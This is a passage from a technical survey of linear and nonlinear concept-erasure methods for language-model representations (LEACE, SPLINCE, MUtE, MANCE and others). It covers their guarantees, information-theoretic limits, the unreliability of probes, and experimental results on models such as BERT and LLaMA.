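Their experiments on LLaMA-2 support the claim that this inner product reflects meaning, but later work questions how much evidence the orthogonality provides. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* examines follow-up work on categories and hierarchies of concepts that uses the same whitening. It finds that the geometry also appears for random concepts and untrained output vectors, and argues that near-orthogonality is expected in high dimensions. In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*,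 Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tested one possible use of the inner product, transferring concept directions between languages. Across 17 models and four language pairs, whitening beat ordinary alignment in 50.3% of comparisons. A control with the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors won 51.0%, so the original eigenvectors gave no detectable benefit.

The stored coordinates may also be less arbitrary than the training objective suggests. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* shows that, in a simplified model, gradient descent can favour solutions in which independent concepts are almost orthogonal in the Euclidean sense. This tendency would make orthogonal projections more reasonable, but training does not guarantee it.

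The dispute doesn't matter for the narrower problem of guarding a concept with the smallest mean squared change. The theorem covers every inner product, so LEACE remains the best choice even if one measures the change with the causal inner product.

### Evidence from 2023 that the choice matters

In the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, where LEACE deleted 17 dimensions and INLP 360, Belrose and colleagues edited one layer at a time and let the later layers run as usual. The two methods led to different conclusions about where BERT relies on parts of speech. With LEACE, editing an early layer changed word prediction only mildly, and the largest drop came from editing layer 11. With INLP, the largest effect came from editing layer 6. INLP's much larger edit also removes other information, so the LEACE result is easier to interpret. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of obliqueness,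 because INLP deleted so many more dimensions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, later recommended replacing INLP with either mean projection, which is orthogonal, or LEACE, which is generally oblique.

A second experiment compared LEACE with SAL, which uses an orthogonal projection to delete the same covariance directions. Belrose and colleagues used each method to remove part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of LLaMA and Pythia, two families of language models, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. Editing one layer changes the inputs to all the later ones, so they fitted and applied the map for each layer before fitting the next. INLP would have been unusable here because the collateral damage that Kumar and colleagues had documented builds up over the layers until the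 output is gibberish.

The table gives each model's prediction loss in bits per byte of text (lower is better), which the paper labels perplexity. The random condition deletes a random subspace of the same rank.

| Model | No removal | Random | LEACE | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
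| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

Removing random directions had almost no effect, so the models depend heavily on the directions that covary with part of speech. SAL did more damage than LEACE in all seven models, and Belrose and colleagues conclude that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated the importance of part of speech. Their version of SAL also lacks the constant term that restores the mean, so the difference between orthogonal and oblique projection may not explain all of the extra damage.

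LEACE also hurt performance. A model that ignores context and guesses words by their overall frequency would score 2.90 on the LLaMA data and 2.66 on the Pythia data. After LEACE, three of the four Pythia models did worse than this baseline. Even the smallest possible change at each layer can add up to a large change in the output.

Oblique projections also have a practical drawback. They can lengthen a centred vector, which orthogonal projections never do. In the two-dimensional example, LEACE sends (0, 1) to (1, 1). At certain layers of some models, the vectors grew until the computation failed. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by averaging the LEACE map with the orthogonal projection when the total variance would otherwise increase. The average still guards the concept because both maps send the same covariances to zero.

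### Preserving a task label with SPLINCE

LEACE treats all changes of the same size alike, whether or not they affect anything useful. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a requirement about a task label W, such as a person's profession. Their method, SPLINCE (SPLICE in an earlier version), finds the map with the smallest mean squared change that satisfies both

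P Cov(H, C) = 0 and P Cov(H, W) = Cov(H, W).

The first condition guards the concept, and the second keeps the covariance with the task unchanged. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) points out that the second condition is stricter than keeping only the size of the covariance.

Both conditions can hold only if no nonzero vector lies in the column spaces of both covariance matrices, since P can't send the same nonzero vector to both zero and itself. When C and W are both binary, the conditions conflict only if the difference between the two concept means is parallel to the difference between the two task means.

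The solution has the same form as LEACE, except that the projection between whitening and unwhitening can be oblique:

P = R⁻¹ T(UᵀT)⁻¹Uᵀ R.

The columns of U are an orthonormal basis for the whitened directions perpendicular to the concept covariance. The columns of T are an orthonormal basis for the space spanned by the whitened task covariance and every direction perpendicular to both covariances. As in LEACE, a constant term restores the mean.

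In the two-dimensional example, suppose the task covariance lies along (a, 1). SPLINCE must send (x₁, x₂) to (ax₂, x₂), which gives a mean squared change of (a − 1)² + 1. If a = 1, this is the LEACE map. If a = 0, the concept and task covariances are perpendicular, but SPLINCE gives the orthogonal projection instead of LEACE, with a mean squared change of 2. SPLINCE and LEACE coincide when the covariances are perpendicular after whitening, not before. A feasible constraint can also require a very large change: if a = 10, the two covariances are almost parallel and the mean squared change is 82, although the total variance of the data is only 3.

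### When the range makes no difference

Preserving the task covariance doesn't preserve any additional information. If P and P′ are projections with the same kernel, then P′H = P′(PH), because H and PH differ only by a vector that P′ maps to zero. Each output can be computed from the other, so they contain the same information about every variable. The range affects only how that information is arranged.

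Holstege and colleagues prove that a linear model trained on the output of either projection makes the same predictions, provided the loss has a unique minimum and there is no regularisation. SAL, LEACE and SPLINCE therefore lead to the same predictions after this kind of retraining. In the example, the orthogonal projection outputs (0, x₂) and LEACE outputs (x₂, x₂). A model that computes 3x₂ can use the weights (0, 3) on the first output or (1.5, 1.5) on the second.

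The two projections stop being interchangeable if training penalises large weights. The squared weights above add up to 9 for the orthogonal projection but 4.5 for LEACE, so the same prediction incurs a larger penalty after the orthogonal projection. The range also matters if the later weights are frozen, as they usually are in a language model. Fixed weights of (1, 2) would compute 2x₂ from the orthogonal projection's output and 3x₂ from LEACE's.

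To test the first case, Holstege and colleagues trained classifiers with such a penalty to identify professors from biographies after removing information about gender, and toxic comments after removing information about the language they were written in. They varied the correlation between concept and task in the training data, then tested on data in which the two were uncorrelated. As the training correlation grew, SPLINCE became more accurate than SAL and LEACE, both overall and on the combination of concept and task labels with the lowest accuracy.

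For the second case, they edited the last layer of three Llama models and left the weights alone. The prompts mentioned a profession, and the researchers measured whether the model preferred "he" or "she" as the next word. Each profession had a stereotype score (high for "plumber", low for "nurse") and a factual score (high for "waiter", low for "waitress"). The aim was to remove the influence of the stereotype and keep that of the facts. Before removal, a one-unit rise in the stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by between 3.59 and 3.98. After removal, the factor was between 0.79 and 0.88 for all three methods, where 1 would mean no influence. The methods differed much more in the factor for the factual score:

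| Model | Original | SAL | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

This is clearer evidence about the range than the scrubbing experiment, because all three methods delete the same directions from the same layer. SPLINCE retained the most factual influence in every model, but that influence rose above its original level in both Llama 2 models and fell below it in Llama 3. Part of the increase may come from how influence is measured. The factors come from a regression on both scores at once, so if the scores are correlated, removing the covariance with one can change the coefficient of the other.

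The second task was to work out which of two professions a pronoun refers to. SPLINCE improved accuracy more than the other methods in two of the three models. The gains were largest on sentences that went against the stereotype.

Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of when SPLINCE should outperform LEACE. SPLINCE sometimes fails in middle layers, where preserving the task covariance can distort the representation badly. It equalises only the overall class means, so a linear classifier may still detect the concept among inputs that share a task label.

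## What can later classifiers still recover, and what would rule it out?

Suppose H is equally likely to be any corner of a square. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) belong to class A, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) belong to class B. Both classes have mean (0, 0), so H linearly guards the class and LEACE would leave H unchanged. But the quadrant of a point determines its class, and a log-linear model with four outputs can identify the quadrant.

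Ravfogel and colleagues construct such a model. Its four outputs have weight vectors α(1, 1), α(−1, 1), α(−1, −1) and α(1, −1), for some α > 0. At the point (1, 1) the scores are 2α, 0, −2α and 0, so the model picks the first output, to which it assigns a probability of 78% if α = 1 and 99.5% if α = 3. A second log-linear model that receives only the name of the chosen output is always right if it answers "A" for the first and third outputs and "B" for the other two.

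The scores alone don't help a linear predictor, because their averages are the same in both classes. The leak comes from the nonlinear step that turns scores into probabilities or a final choice. With α = 1, the probabilities of the first and third outputs add up to 0.79 at both points in class A and 0.21 at both points in class B. *LEACE* mentions this kind of leak in a footnote and points out that two stacked classifiers don't form a linear predictor. Its theorem still holds, but it doesn't cover a system in which one linear model predicts a person's profession and passes the answer to another.

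### Classifiers with two outputs

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a binary linear classifier cannot leak a binary concept in this way, but only for what they call discretised log-linear models. Such a model assigns probability δ to the class with the higher score and 1 − δ to the other, however close the scores are. Let Ŷ be the output of any binary linear classifier applied to PH. If the V-information from PH to C is below ε for the discretised family, then the V-information from Ŷ to C is also below ε.

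There are only four ways to turn a yes-or-no answer into a guess about C: copy it, reverse it, always guess the first class, or always guess the second. Each is a linear threshold rule on PH or a constant, so the family already contains it. Ŷ therefore can't reveal anything about C that the family couldn't extract from PH directly.

Discretising the models changes what it means to guard a concept. When δ is above one half, the log loss depends only on how often the model is right, so

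I_V(PH → C) = [ Acc_V(C | PH) − Acc_V(C) ] · log₂( δ / (1 − δ) ).

The theorem therefore assumes that linear rules gain little accuracy, and equal means do not ensure this. In the four-point example, the rule "answer A if x₁ + x₂ > 1" is right at three of the four points. With δ = 0.9, the discretised V-information is 0.25 × log₂ 9 = 0.79 bits, so the theorem's guarantee is very weak here.

The statement is false for ordinary log-linear models. Their V-information about the class is zero at the four points, but the answer to that one rule provides 0.31 bits about it. A "yes" means class A, and a "no" lowers the probability of A to one third. So even a binary classifier's output can leak a concept that H linearly guards.

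Ravfogel and colleagues also limit how differently a binary linear classifier can treat two groups. If the two values of C are equally common and no linear rule on PH beats guessing by as much as ε in accuracy, then

Σ over y of | Pr(Ŷ = y | C = 0) − Pr(Ŷ = y | C = 1) | ≤ 4ε.

To see why, suppose the classifier outputs "yes" for a larger share of one group than of the other, with a difference of d. Someone who guesses the group from the output is then right with probability 1/2 + d/2. This is at most 1/2 + ε, so d is at most 2ε. The "no" shares differ by the same amount, so the two differences sum to at most 4ε. The bound can't be tightened, because the four points reach it. Their best gain in accuracy is ε = 0.25, and the rule above outputs "yes" for half of class A and none of class B, so the sum is 1, which equals 4ε.

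The bound fails if one group is much larger. Suppose 90% of verbs are singular, and H is a binary feature that equals 1 for 10% of singular verbs and 80% of plural ones. When H is 1, "singular" is still the better guess, because 9% of all verbs are singular with H = 1 and only 8% are plural with H = 1. No rule based on H therefore beats always guessing "singular", and ε can be as small as we like. But a classifier that outputs H still returns 1 for 80% of plural verbs and 10% of singular ones. The groups only need to be balanced over the whole dataset, though, not within each profession or other task class.

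### Classifiers with more outputs

A multiclass log-linear classifier can reveal a binary concept C almost completely, even if the representation guards it, when hyperplanes through the origin divide the space into regions that each have a single value of C. Ravfogel and colleagues call this a Voronoi distribution. They prove that for any η > 0 there is such a classifier whose predictions have more than 1 − η bits of V-information about C.

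The construction generalises the quadrant classifier. Let θₖ be a vector perpendicular to hyperplane k, and let sⱼₖ be 1 or −1 according to the side on which region j lies. The output for region j has the weight vector α Σₖ sⱼₖθₖ. For a vector h in region j, its score exceeds the score of any other region m by

α Σₖ (sⱼₖ − sₘₖ) θₖᵀh = 2α Σ |θₖᵀh|,

where the second sum covers only the hyperplanes that separate the two regions. There is at least one of these, so the difference is positive and the model picks the right region.

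The published proof contains a slip here, though its conclusion is correct. The ratio of the two softmax probabilities is the exponential of the score difference, so it grows without bound as α increases. The paper gives the limit as 1, which would make the two regions equally likely and leave the class hidden.

The theorem also needs three corrections:

- It places the Voronoi condition on H, but the classifier receives PH. Suppose the class is the sign of the first coordinate, and the second coordinate is independent of the first. H satisfies the condition, but if P deletes the first coordinate, no classifier can recover anything. The condition has to hold after the removal.
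- It uses the same number K for the hyperplanes and the outputs. The construction needs one output per region, and two lines already make four regions. (Fewer can be enough. If the scores may include constants, three outputs with scores x₁ + x₂ − 1, −x₁ − x₂ − 1 and 0 reveal the class in the four-point example.)
- The figure of 1 − η assumes that the two values of C are equally common. In general the limit is Ent(C), which is 0.88 bits for a 70:30 split.

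The theorem doesn't show that real representations meet the condition, so Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on BERT vectors of biographies. They removed gender with RLACE, after which log-linear models predicted it at most two percentage points better than always guessing the most common gender. Then they trained two log-linear models together. The first assigned each biography one of k labels, and the second predicted the person's gender from that label alone. With 4 to 8 labels, the pair recovered almost all the information about gender on held-out biographies. With two labels, it recovered some, but less than a classifier could from the original vectors.

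The first model in this experiment could use whatever labels best revealed gender, rather than having to predict professions. When the researchers instead trained it to tell two professions apart, using 15 different pairs, its outputs revealed much less about gender. The experiment therefore shows that a linear classifier can leak nearly all the information about gender, but not that one trained for an ordinary purpose will.

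*LEACE* suggests that ordinary training can bring back some bias. Belrose and colleagues measured the gap between genders in how often a profession classifier was right, taking the root mean square over professions. Removing gender from the BERT vectors reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier to the edited vectors raised its accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1%, but also raised the gap to 0.158.

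### Statistical independence

A stronger definition rules out all such recovery. It requires the edited representation to be statistically independent of the concept. Writing P(H) for the edited representation, since P may now be nonlinear, the condition is

I(C; P(H)) = 0.

If P(H) has the same distribution in every class of C, then by the data-processing inequality no later computation on P(H) can recover anything about C, however many layers or outputs it has. Linear guardedness requires only that P(H) have the same mean in every class.

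In the four-point example, deleting the second coordinate is enough. Both classes then consist of 1 and −1 in equal proportions.

The zero map also makes P(H) independent of C, so a method for achieving independence needs a separate term or constraint to preserve information. One natural choice is to maximise I(P(H); H), the information that the edited representation retains about the original, over all maps that satisfy the independence condition.

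### How much information can survive

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, build on earlier work in information theory to calculate this maximum. If P(H) is independent of C, and P receives H but not the label, then

I(P(H); H) ≤ Ent(H | C).

The proof splits the information that P(H) has about the pair (H, C) in two ways. It equals I(P(H); H) + I(P(H); C | H), and the second term is zero because P uses only H. It also equals I(P(H); C) + I(P(H); H | C), and the first term is zero because P(H) and C are independent. So I(P(H); H) equals I(P(H); H | C), which can't exceed Ent(H | C). It reaches this bound exactly when P(H) and C together determine H.

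Since Ent(H | C) = Ent(H) − I(C;H), perfect removal loses at least as many bits as H contained about the concept. In the four-point example, H has 2 bits of entropy and 1 bit of information about the class, so perfect removal can preserve at most 1 bit. Keeping one coordinate reaches this limit.

A related result by Calmon and colleagues bounds the leakage under partial removal. If P(H) must keep at least u bits about H, the smallest possible leakage is between u − Ent(H | C) and u · I(C;H)/Ent(H). For the four points, keeping 1.5 bits means leaking at least 0.5 bits, and some choice of P leaks no more than 0.75 bits.

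Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues construct maps that reach the limit, assuming that H has finitely many possible values and that no value occurs in more than one class. If the class distributions differ only in the names of the values, a map can send each class one-to-one onto the same set of outputs.

The paper's claim that the limit is otherwise out of reach is true only of deterministic maps. Suppose class A has two equally likely representations and class B, which is equally common, has only one. A deterministic map sends the B representation to a single output, so it must send both A representations there too if the output is to be independent of the class. The output then retains no information about H. A randomised map can send the two A representations to different outputs and send the B representation to either one with equal probability. The result is independent of the class and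 retains 0.5 bits about H, which is exactly Ent(H | C). The paper's method uses randomised maps of this kind when the distributions differ.

On synthetic data, the method removed the concept completely and reached the limit when the class distributions matched. INLP and LEACE retained more information but leaked the concept. With real embeddings, the researchers had to estimate the distributions from samples, so the guarantee, which requires known distributions, did not apply. They still measured less leakage than with earlier methods when they removed gender from GloVe word vectors and religion from OpenAI's text embeddings.

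The limit is also only on the number of bits retained, regardless of what they describe. Suppose H identifies a male nurse, a male plumber, a female nurse or a female plumber, all equally likely. One map merges the two nurses and the two plumbers. Another merges the male nurse with the female plumber and the male plumber with the female nurse. Both outputs are independent of gender and retain 1 bit about H, the maximum, but the first reveals everyone's profession and the second reveals nothing about it. A useful method therefore needs a criterion beyond independence and the number of bits retained to choose which pairs to merge.

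### Matching distributions with a projection

One approach is to allow only maps that respect the geometry of the representation. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, by Saillenfest and Lemberger, looks for an orthogonal projection of a chosen rank that makes the class distributions as similar as possible. To compare two classes, it uses the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)].

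Here a and a′ are edited vectors drawn independently from one class, and b and b′ are drawn the same way from the other. The function k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/2σ²) is a similarity that falls from 1 towards 0 as two vectors move apart. The quantity is zero exactly when the two distributions are identical. For the four points with σ = 1, it is 0.75 before removal and 0 after deleting either coordinate.

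The method, LEOPARD, uses gradient descent to minimise this quantity summed over all pairs of classes. A second term keeps the matrix close to an orthogonal projection, and a final step replaces it with the nearest exact orthogonal projection. The map's form and rank determine how much of the representation is preserved. A higher rank keeps more of the representation but also more of the concept. Saillenfest and Lemberger say that no single rank is best for every use.

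A nonzero projection that gives both classes the same distribution may not exist. Suppose one class is spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 and the other around a circle of radius 2 with the same centre. When both are projected onto any line, the second class extends twice as far as the first, so only the zero map makes the distributions equal. A nonlinear map could make them equal by discarding the radius and keeping the angle.

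Training also never brings the discrepancy exactly to zero, and a small discrepancy can leave a difference in means that a linear classifier can detect. A second version of LEOPARD therefore starts with an orthogonal version of LEACE, which makes the means equal. Any linear map applied afterwards keeps them equal, so linear predictors cannot recover the concept even if training is imperfect. This guarantee does not cover nonlinear predictors, and the means are exactly equal only on the data used to fit LEACE.

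### A separate map for each class

*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) extends the one-to-one maps of Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues to continuous representations. It first predicts each vector's class, then applies an invertible map chosen for that class. It builds these maps by repeatedly rotating the space and reshaping each coordinate so that every class approaches the same standard Gaussian. The first of these steps roughly aligns the class centres, which favours merging vectors that differ by the shift between centres. For example, the vector for a male nurse is more likely to end up near the vector for a female nurse than near the one for a female plumber.

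If every prediction were correct and the process ran to convergence, P(H) would be independent of C and nothing else would be lost. But the theory also assumes that every region of the space has positive probability in every class, so no predictor based on H can always be right. Saillenfest treats the perfect predictor as an idealisation and shows that prediction errors prevent exact convergence.

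A one-dimensional example shows how the errors leak information. Let both classes be Gaussian with variance 1, class A with mean 2 and class B with mean −2. The ideal map subtracts 2 in class A and adds 2 in class B. A predictor that infers the class from the sign of h is right 97.7% of the time. But it moves members of class A below 0 up instead of down, so almost none of them end up below −2. Some members of class B still do, so an edited value below −2 almost certainly comes from class B.

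In tests on four text datasets, MUtE reduced a nonlinear probe's accuracy to near that of always guessing the most common label. On the biographies, MUtE lowered profession accuracy from 80.0% to 70.2%, while FaRM and KRaM, two earlier methods that use neural networks to remove concepts, lowered it to 55.4% and 51.2%. On tweets, where the aim was to remove race and keep sentiment, sentiment accuracy was slightly lower with MUtE (71.0%) than with FaRM (73.3%) or KRaM (73.1%).

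MUtE didn't make the edited biography vectors independent of gender. It reduced a profession classifier's demographic parity gap, which compares the classifier's decisions for men and women, from 0.572 to 0.391. If the edited vectors were independent of gender, this gap would be zero for every classifier, apart from sampling noise. FaRM and KRaM also left gaps, of 0.314 and 0.285.

### Reconstruction plus independence

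*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, by Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, trains an encoder P and a decoder D. The encoder receives H and outputs the edited representation. The decoder receives that output together with the true label and tries to reconstruct H. The loss is

E‖H − D(P(H), C)‖² + λ · HSIC(P(H), C).

HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, is a kernel measure of dependence that is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. The reconstruction term encourages the encoder to keep everything the label doesn't supply. In the four-point example, an ideal encoder outputs x₁, and the decoder recovers x₂ as x₁ for class A and −x₁ for class B.

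The theorem assumes that C and some other content, Z, together determine H, that H in turn determines both, and that C and Z are independent. If the decoder reconstructs H perfectly and P(H) is exactly independent of C, then

I(P(H); H) = Ent(H | C) = Ent(Z).

Perfect reconstruction means that P(H) and C together determine H, so by the earlier bound, P(H) retains the maximum possible information. The proof covers discrete variables, although the experiments use continuous vectors.

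Simai and colleagues say that the theorem describes representations that meet these conditions and does not show that training will find one. They also prove a weaker result for imperfect reconstruction. Suppose that, for a fixed label, recovering Z from H magnifies errors by at most a factor of L. Then someone who knows P(H) and C can estimate Z with a mean squared error of at most L² times the reconstruction error. This result applies even if training doesn't reach an ideal solution, but L is unknown for a real language model. The result also guarantees only preservation, since an encoder that outputs H unchanged reconstructs it perfectly without removing anything.

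There is no matching guarantee for removal when HSIC is small but not zero. A proof in the same paper shows why HSIC cannot substitute for mutual information. Multiplying a vector by a tiny positive number leaves its mutual information with any other variable unchanged, because the operation is invertible, but it brings HSIC close to zero if the kernel width is fixed. Simai and colleagues use this to criticise Obliviator, an earlier nonlinear method that relies on HSIC to preserve information, but the same argument applies to their own removal term. Adjusting the kernel to the scale of the vectors, as they do in a simulation, prevents this failure, but a small HSIC still doesn't give a bound on mutual information in bits.

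The measured results are still good. The table gives approximate accuracies on the biographies at similar levels of remaining gender information. Obliviator's range covers its versions with and without profession labels. The autoencoder never uses those labels.

| Source of vectors | Gender accuracy (%) | Profession, autoencoder (%) | Profession, Obliviator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56 | 74 | 56–61 |
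| GPT-2 | 58 | 70 | 56–65 |
| DeepSeek | 57 | 76 | 50–70 |
| LLaMA | 63 | 81 | 66–74 |

Accuracy at predicting gender is close to chance for BERT but clearly above chance for LLaMA, so the assumption of exact independence fails for LLaMA.

### Removing what a nonlinear probe finds

*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) edits each vector using the gradient of a probe, a small neural network trained to predict the concept, rather than trying to match whole distributions. The gradient gives a direction in which to change the vector. The method keeps only the part of that direction along which nearby natural representations vary, and limits the step to a fraction of the distance to those neighbours. It repeats this many times, retraining the probe every eight rounds. The idea is that real representations occupy a small, curved part of the space, and that edits that stay within it will do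 less damage to other concepts.

They tested it in 119 settings. Thirty-nine pair one of 13 language models with one of three concepts (gender, sycophancy and safety), and 80 pair one of 40 attributes of face images with one of two sets of other attributes to preserve. For each method, they limited how far accuracy on the preserved concepts could fall, then reported the gap between a new nonlinear probe's accuracy on the removed concept and the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. The table gives the average gap in percentage points for the language models, and how many of the 39 settings each method completed within the limit.

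| Method | Limit of 1 point | Limit of 3 points | Limit of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 19.1 (38) | 19.0 (39) | 19.0 (39) |
| LEACE, then MANCE | 1.5 (38) | 1.0 (39) | 0.6 (39) |
| LEACE and covariance matching, then MANCE | 1.7 (33) | 0.1 (37) | 0.0 (39) |

Covariance matching removes the directions in which the spread of the two classes differs most. A control used the same preparation and steps of similar strength but didn't restrict the direction of the steps. It left 6 to 10 points of leakage and exceeded the limit more often, which supports staying close to natural representations. On the face images, when the preserved attributes were those most correlated with the target and the limit was 3 points, the full method stayed within the limit for 34 of 40 attributes and Obliviator for 15.

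The researchers chose the best stopping point for each method by its scores on the test data, which makes the leakage look smaller than it would be on fresh data. Two of the paper's tables also conflict on Obliviator, with one showing it within the 1-point limit in 13 language settings and the other in all 39.

Avitan and colleagues present their figures as measurements made with a fixed type of probe and do not claim that the concept is unrecoverable. MANCE can even undo the guarantee from the initial LEACE step, because it moves each vector differently and can make the class means unequal again.

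### Is general removal intractable?

In 2023, before any of these methods, Belrose and colleagues conjectured that, without detailed knowledge of how the data were generated, no tractable method can both stop every nonlinear predictor from recovering a concept and preserve the other information. They pointed to earlier kernel methods, which protected only against the kernel used to fit them. They also suspected that erasing a concept is at least as hard as extracting it, which can be infeasible in the worst case. For example, a representation could contain the concept in encrypted form, which no one could decode in a reasonable time without the key, under standard assumptions about computational complexity.

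The methods above would fail on such a representation. MANCE's probe would do no better than guessing, so it would provide no useful gradient. MUtE would have no accurate predictor for choosing its maps. Every probe tested could score at chance on the edited vectors even if those vectors completely determined the concept, so chance-level accuracy can't establish independence, however many probe settings are tested.

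The later theorems don't refute the conjecture either. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues assume the distributions are known, which comes close to the exception Belrose and colleagues allow. Simai and colleagues assume training has already achieved independence and perfect reconstruction. Neither result provides a procedure guaranteed to work from a finite sample of an unknown distribution.

But the encryption argument concerns the worst case, and nothing suggests that language models encrypt gender. The nonlinear methods work as well as they do because probes can find most of what needs removing. If the aim is to keep feasible classifiers from using a concept, leaving it in a form they can't decode is harmless. Guardedness against a broad family of nonlinear predictors would then be enough, although none of these methods guarantees even that after finite training. The worst case could become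 more realistic if developers built removal into training. Belrose and colleagues suggest that a network trained this way might learn to encode the concept in a form that the removal constraint doesn't cover.

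## Why is zero information the wrong target when features are correlated?

The definitions so far aim for a representation that reveals nothing about the concept, either to linear predictors or to any predictor. This is a bad target if the concept is correlated with something worth keeping. When most nurses in a dataset are women, any representation that shows who is a nurse also gives some information about gender. Holstege and colleagues give the example of a CV-screening program, where removing gender from the representations can make the program worse at recognising professions because many professions are strongly associated with one gender.

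### How a probe comes to use the wrong feature

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, define success by where a feature comes from rather than by what it predicts. They call a feature concept-causal if changing the concept in the input changes the feature. Removal succeeds if it deletes the concept-causal features and leaves the main task's features intact. They then prove that a linear probe can confuse the two kinds of feature even under favourable conditions. The proof makes three assumptions:

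1. The representation H is fixed, and its coordinates divide into task features and concept features.
2. The concept features alone separate the two values of the concept perfectly, with a linear boundary.
3. Consider the best probe that uses only the concept features. For the data points nearest its boundary, the task features also separate the two values of the concept.

If the data are centred and the probe maximises its margin (the distance from the boundary to the nearest point), the probe gives some weight to the task features, although they can't improve its accuracy. On separable data, logistic regression approaches the same boundary if training continues long enough.

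If a probe uses only concept features, rotating its weights slightly towards the task features increases its margin. For a small angle t, the contribution of the concept features falls by an amount proportional to t², while the contribution of the task features grows in proportion to t. By the third assumption, the task features' contribution has the right sign for all the points nearest the boundary, so these points end up further from it. The other points started further away, and a small enough rotation leaves them outside the original margin.

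For example, suppose the first coordinate of H is positive for plumbers and negative for nurses, and the second is positive for men and negative for women. Male plumbers are at (1, 1), female nurses at (−1, −1), male nurses at (−1, 3) and female plumbers at (1, −3). A probe for gender that uses only the second coordinate has a margin of 1. The direction (1, 1)/√2 gives the largest possible margin, 1.41, so a probe trained to maximize the margin weights profession and gender equally.

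INLP then deletes this direction, which sends (h₁, h₂) to ((h₁ − h₂)/2, (h₂ − h₁)/2). Male plumbers and female nurses both land on (0, 0), so a classifier that read profession from the first coordinate and ignored gender can no longer tell them apart. Its input now also depends on gender. For example, a male plumber at (1, 3) would move to (−1, 1), and the classifier would label him a nurse. Gender can still be predicted, because male nurses are now at (−2, 2) and female plumbers at (2, −2). INLP would therefore train another probe and delete the only direction left.

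Kumar and colleagues prove that this can happen in general. The first projection either mixes the two kinds of feature or, if the probe gives the concept features no weight, damages only the task features. Later projections can't repair the damage. Deleting each new direction also shortens the vectors, and after enough rounds nothing may be left.

### Better probes would not solve the problem

The third assumption concerns only the points nearest the boundary, so the probe can go wrong even if the concept and the task are uncorrelated overall. In the example, the margin would be the same if all four groups were equally common. Mean projection would do better in that case, because the average man would be at (0, 2) and the average woman at (0, −2). The projection would therefore delete exactly the gender axis.

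Now suppose that 80% of the men are plumbers and 80% of the women are nurses. The means become (0.6, 1.4) and (−0.6, −1.4), and mean projection and LEACE both delete a direction that partly encodes profession. Any method that linearly guards gender must change the profession coordinate, because its mean differs between men and women. If the two genders are equally common, deleting only the gender coordinate leaves 0.28 bits of information about gender.

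Kumar and colleagues conjectured that any method based on probing classifiers would fail in similar ways. The example suggests that the problem extends beyond those methods, since neither mean projection nor LEACE trains a probe. Holstege and colleagues note that several earlier attempts to retain more task information gave up linear guardedness.

### Removing a concept that a classifier doesn't use

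To test INLP against a known correct result, Kumar and colleagues trained "clean" classifiers on examples that all had the same value of the concept, so that the classifiers could not learn to rely on it. Removing the concept should leave these classifiers' accuracy unchanged.

One experiment used 1,000 artificial sentences, each represented by the sum of its words' GloVe vectors. The task was to detect number words such as "fifteen", and the concept to remove was sentence length, which the researchers increased by adding the word "pad" ten times. They applied INLP to remove length and kept the task classifier frozen. The classifier's accuracy eventually fell to 50%, the level of guessing, whatever the correlation between the two labels, and it fell faster when the correlation was higher.

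Stopping as soon as accuracy drops, a rule meant to prevent this collapse, didn't solve the problem. When the two labels agreed in 80% of examples, the drop came at about the seventh projection. By then, INLP had made a clean classifier depend on the concept, sentence length. Changing a sentence's length changed the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP.

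The results on real text were similar. In MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the task was to detect contradictions and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Accuracy fell to chance at every nonzero level of correlation. On two sets of tweets, where the concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%.

A frozen classifier can fail because its features have been mixed together or because they have been removed, so these figures don't show how much task information INLP destroyed. But they undermine the reasoning behind amnesic probing, which treats a drop in accuracy after a concept is removed as evidence that the network used the concept. These classifiers didn't use it, and their accuracy dropped anyway. Elazar and colleagues compared INLP with deleting random directions, but this control doesn't rule out such drops, because random directions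 are unlikely to line up with features correlated with the concept.

Kumar and colleagues also tested adversarial removal, which trains the network to do its task while making a probe for the concept fail. On MultiNLI, the probe's accuracy stopped falling at a level that depended on the correlation between the task and concept labels. Even perfect removal should produce this pattern. If the two labels agree 80% of the time, a probe can still predict the concept with 80% accuracy from a representation that contains only the task label. But a representation that retains concept features can give the same result, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show whether removal worked.

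They therefore proposed a "spuriousness score" based on the examples that go against the correlation, such as male nurses and female plumbers:

score = | 1 − Acc / Acc_clean |.

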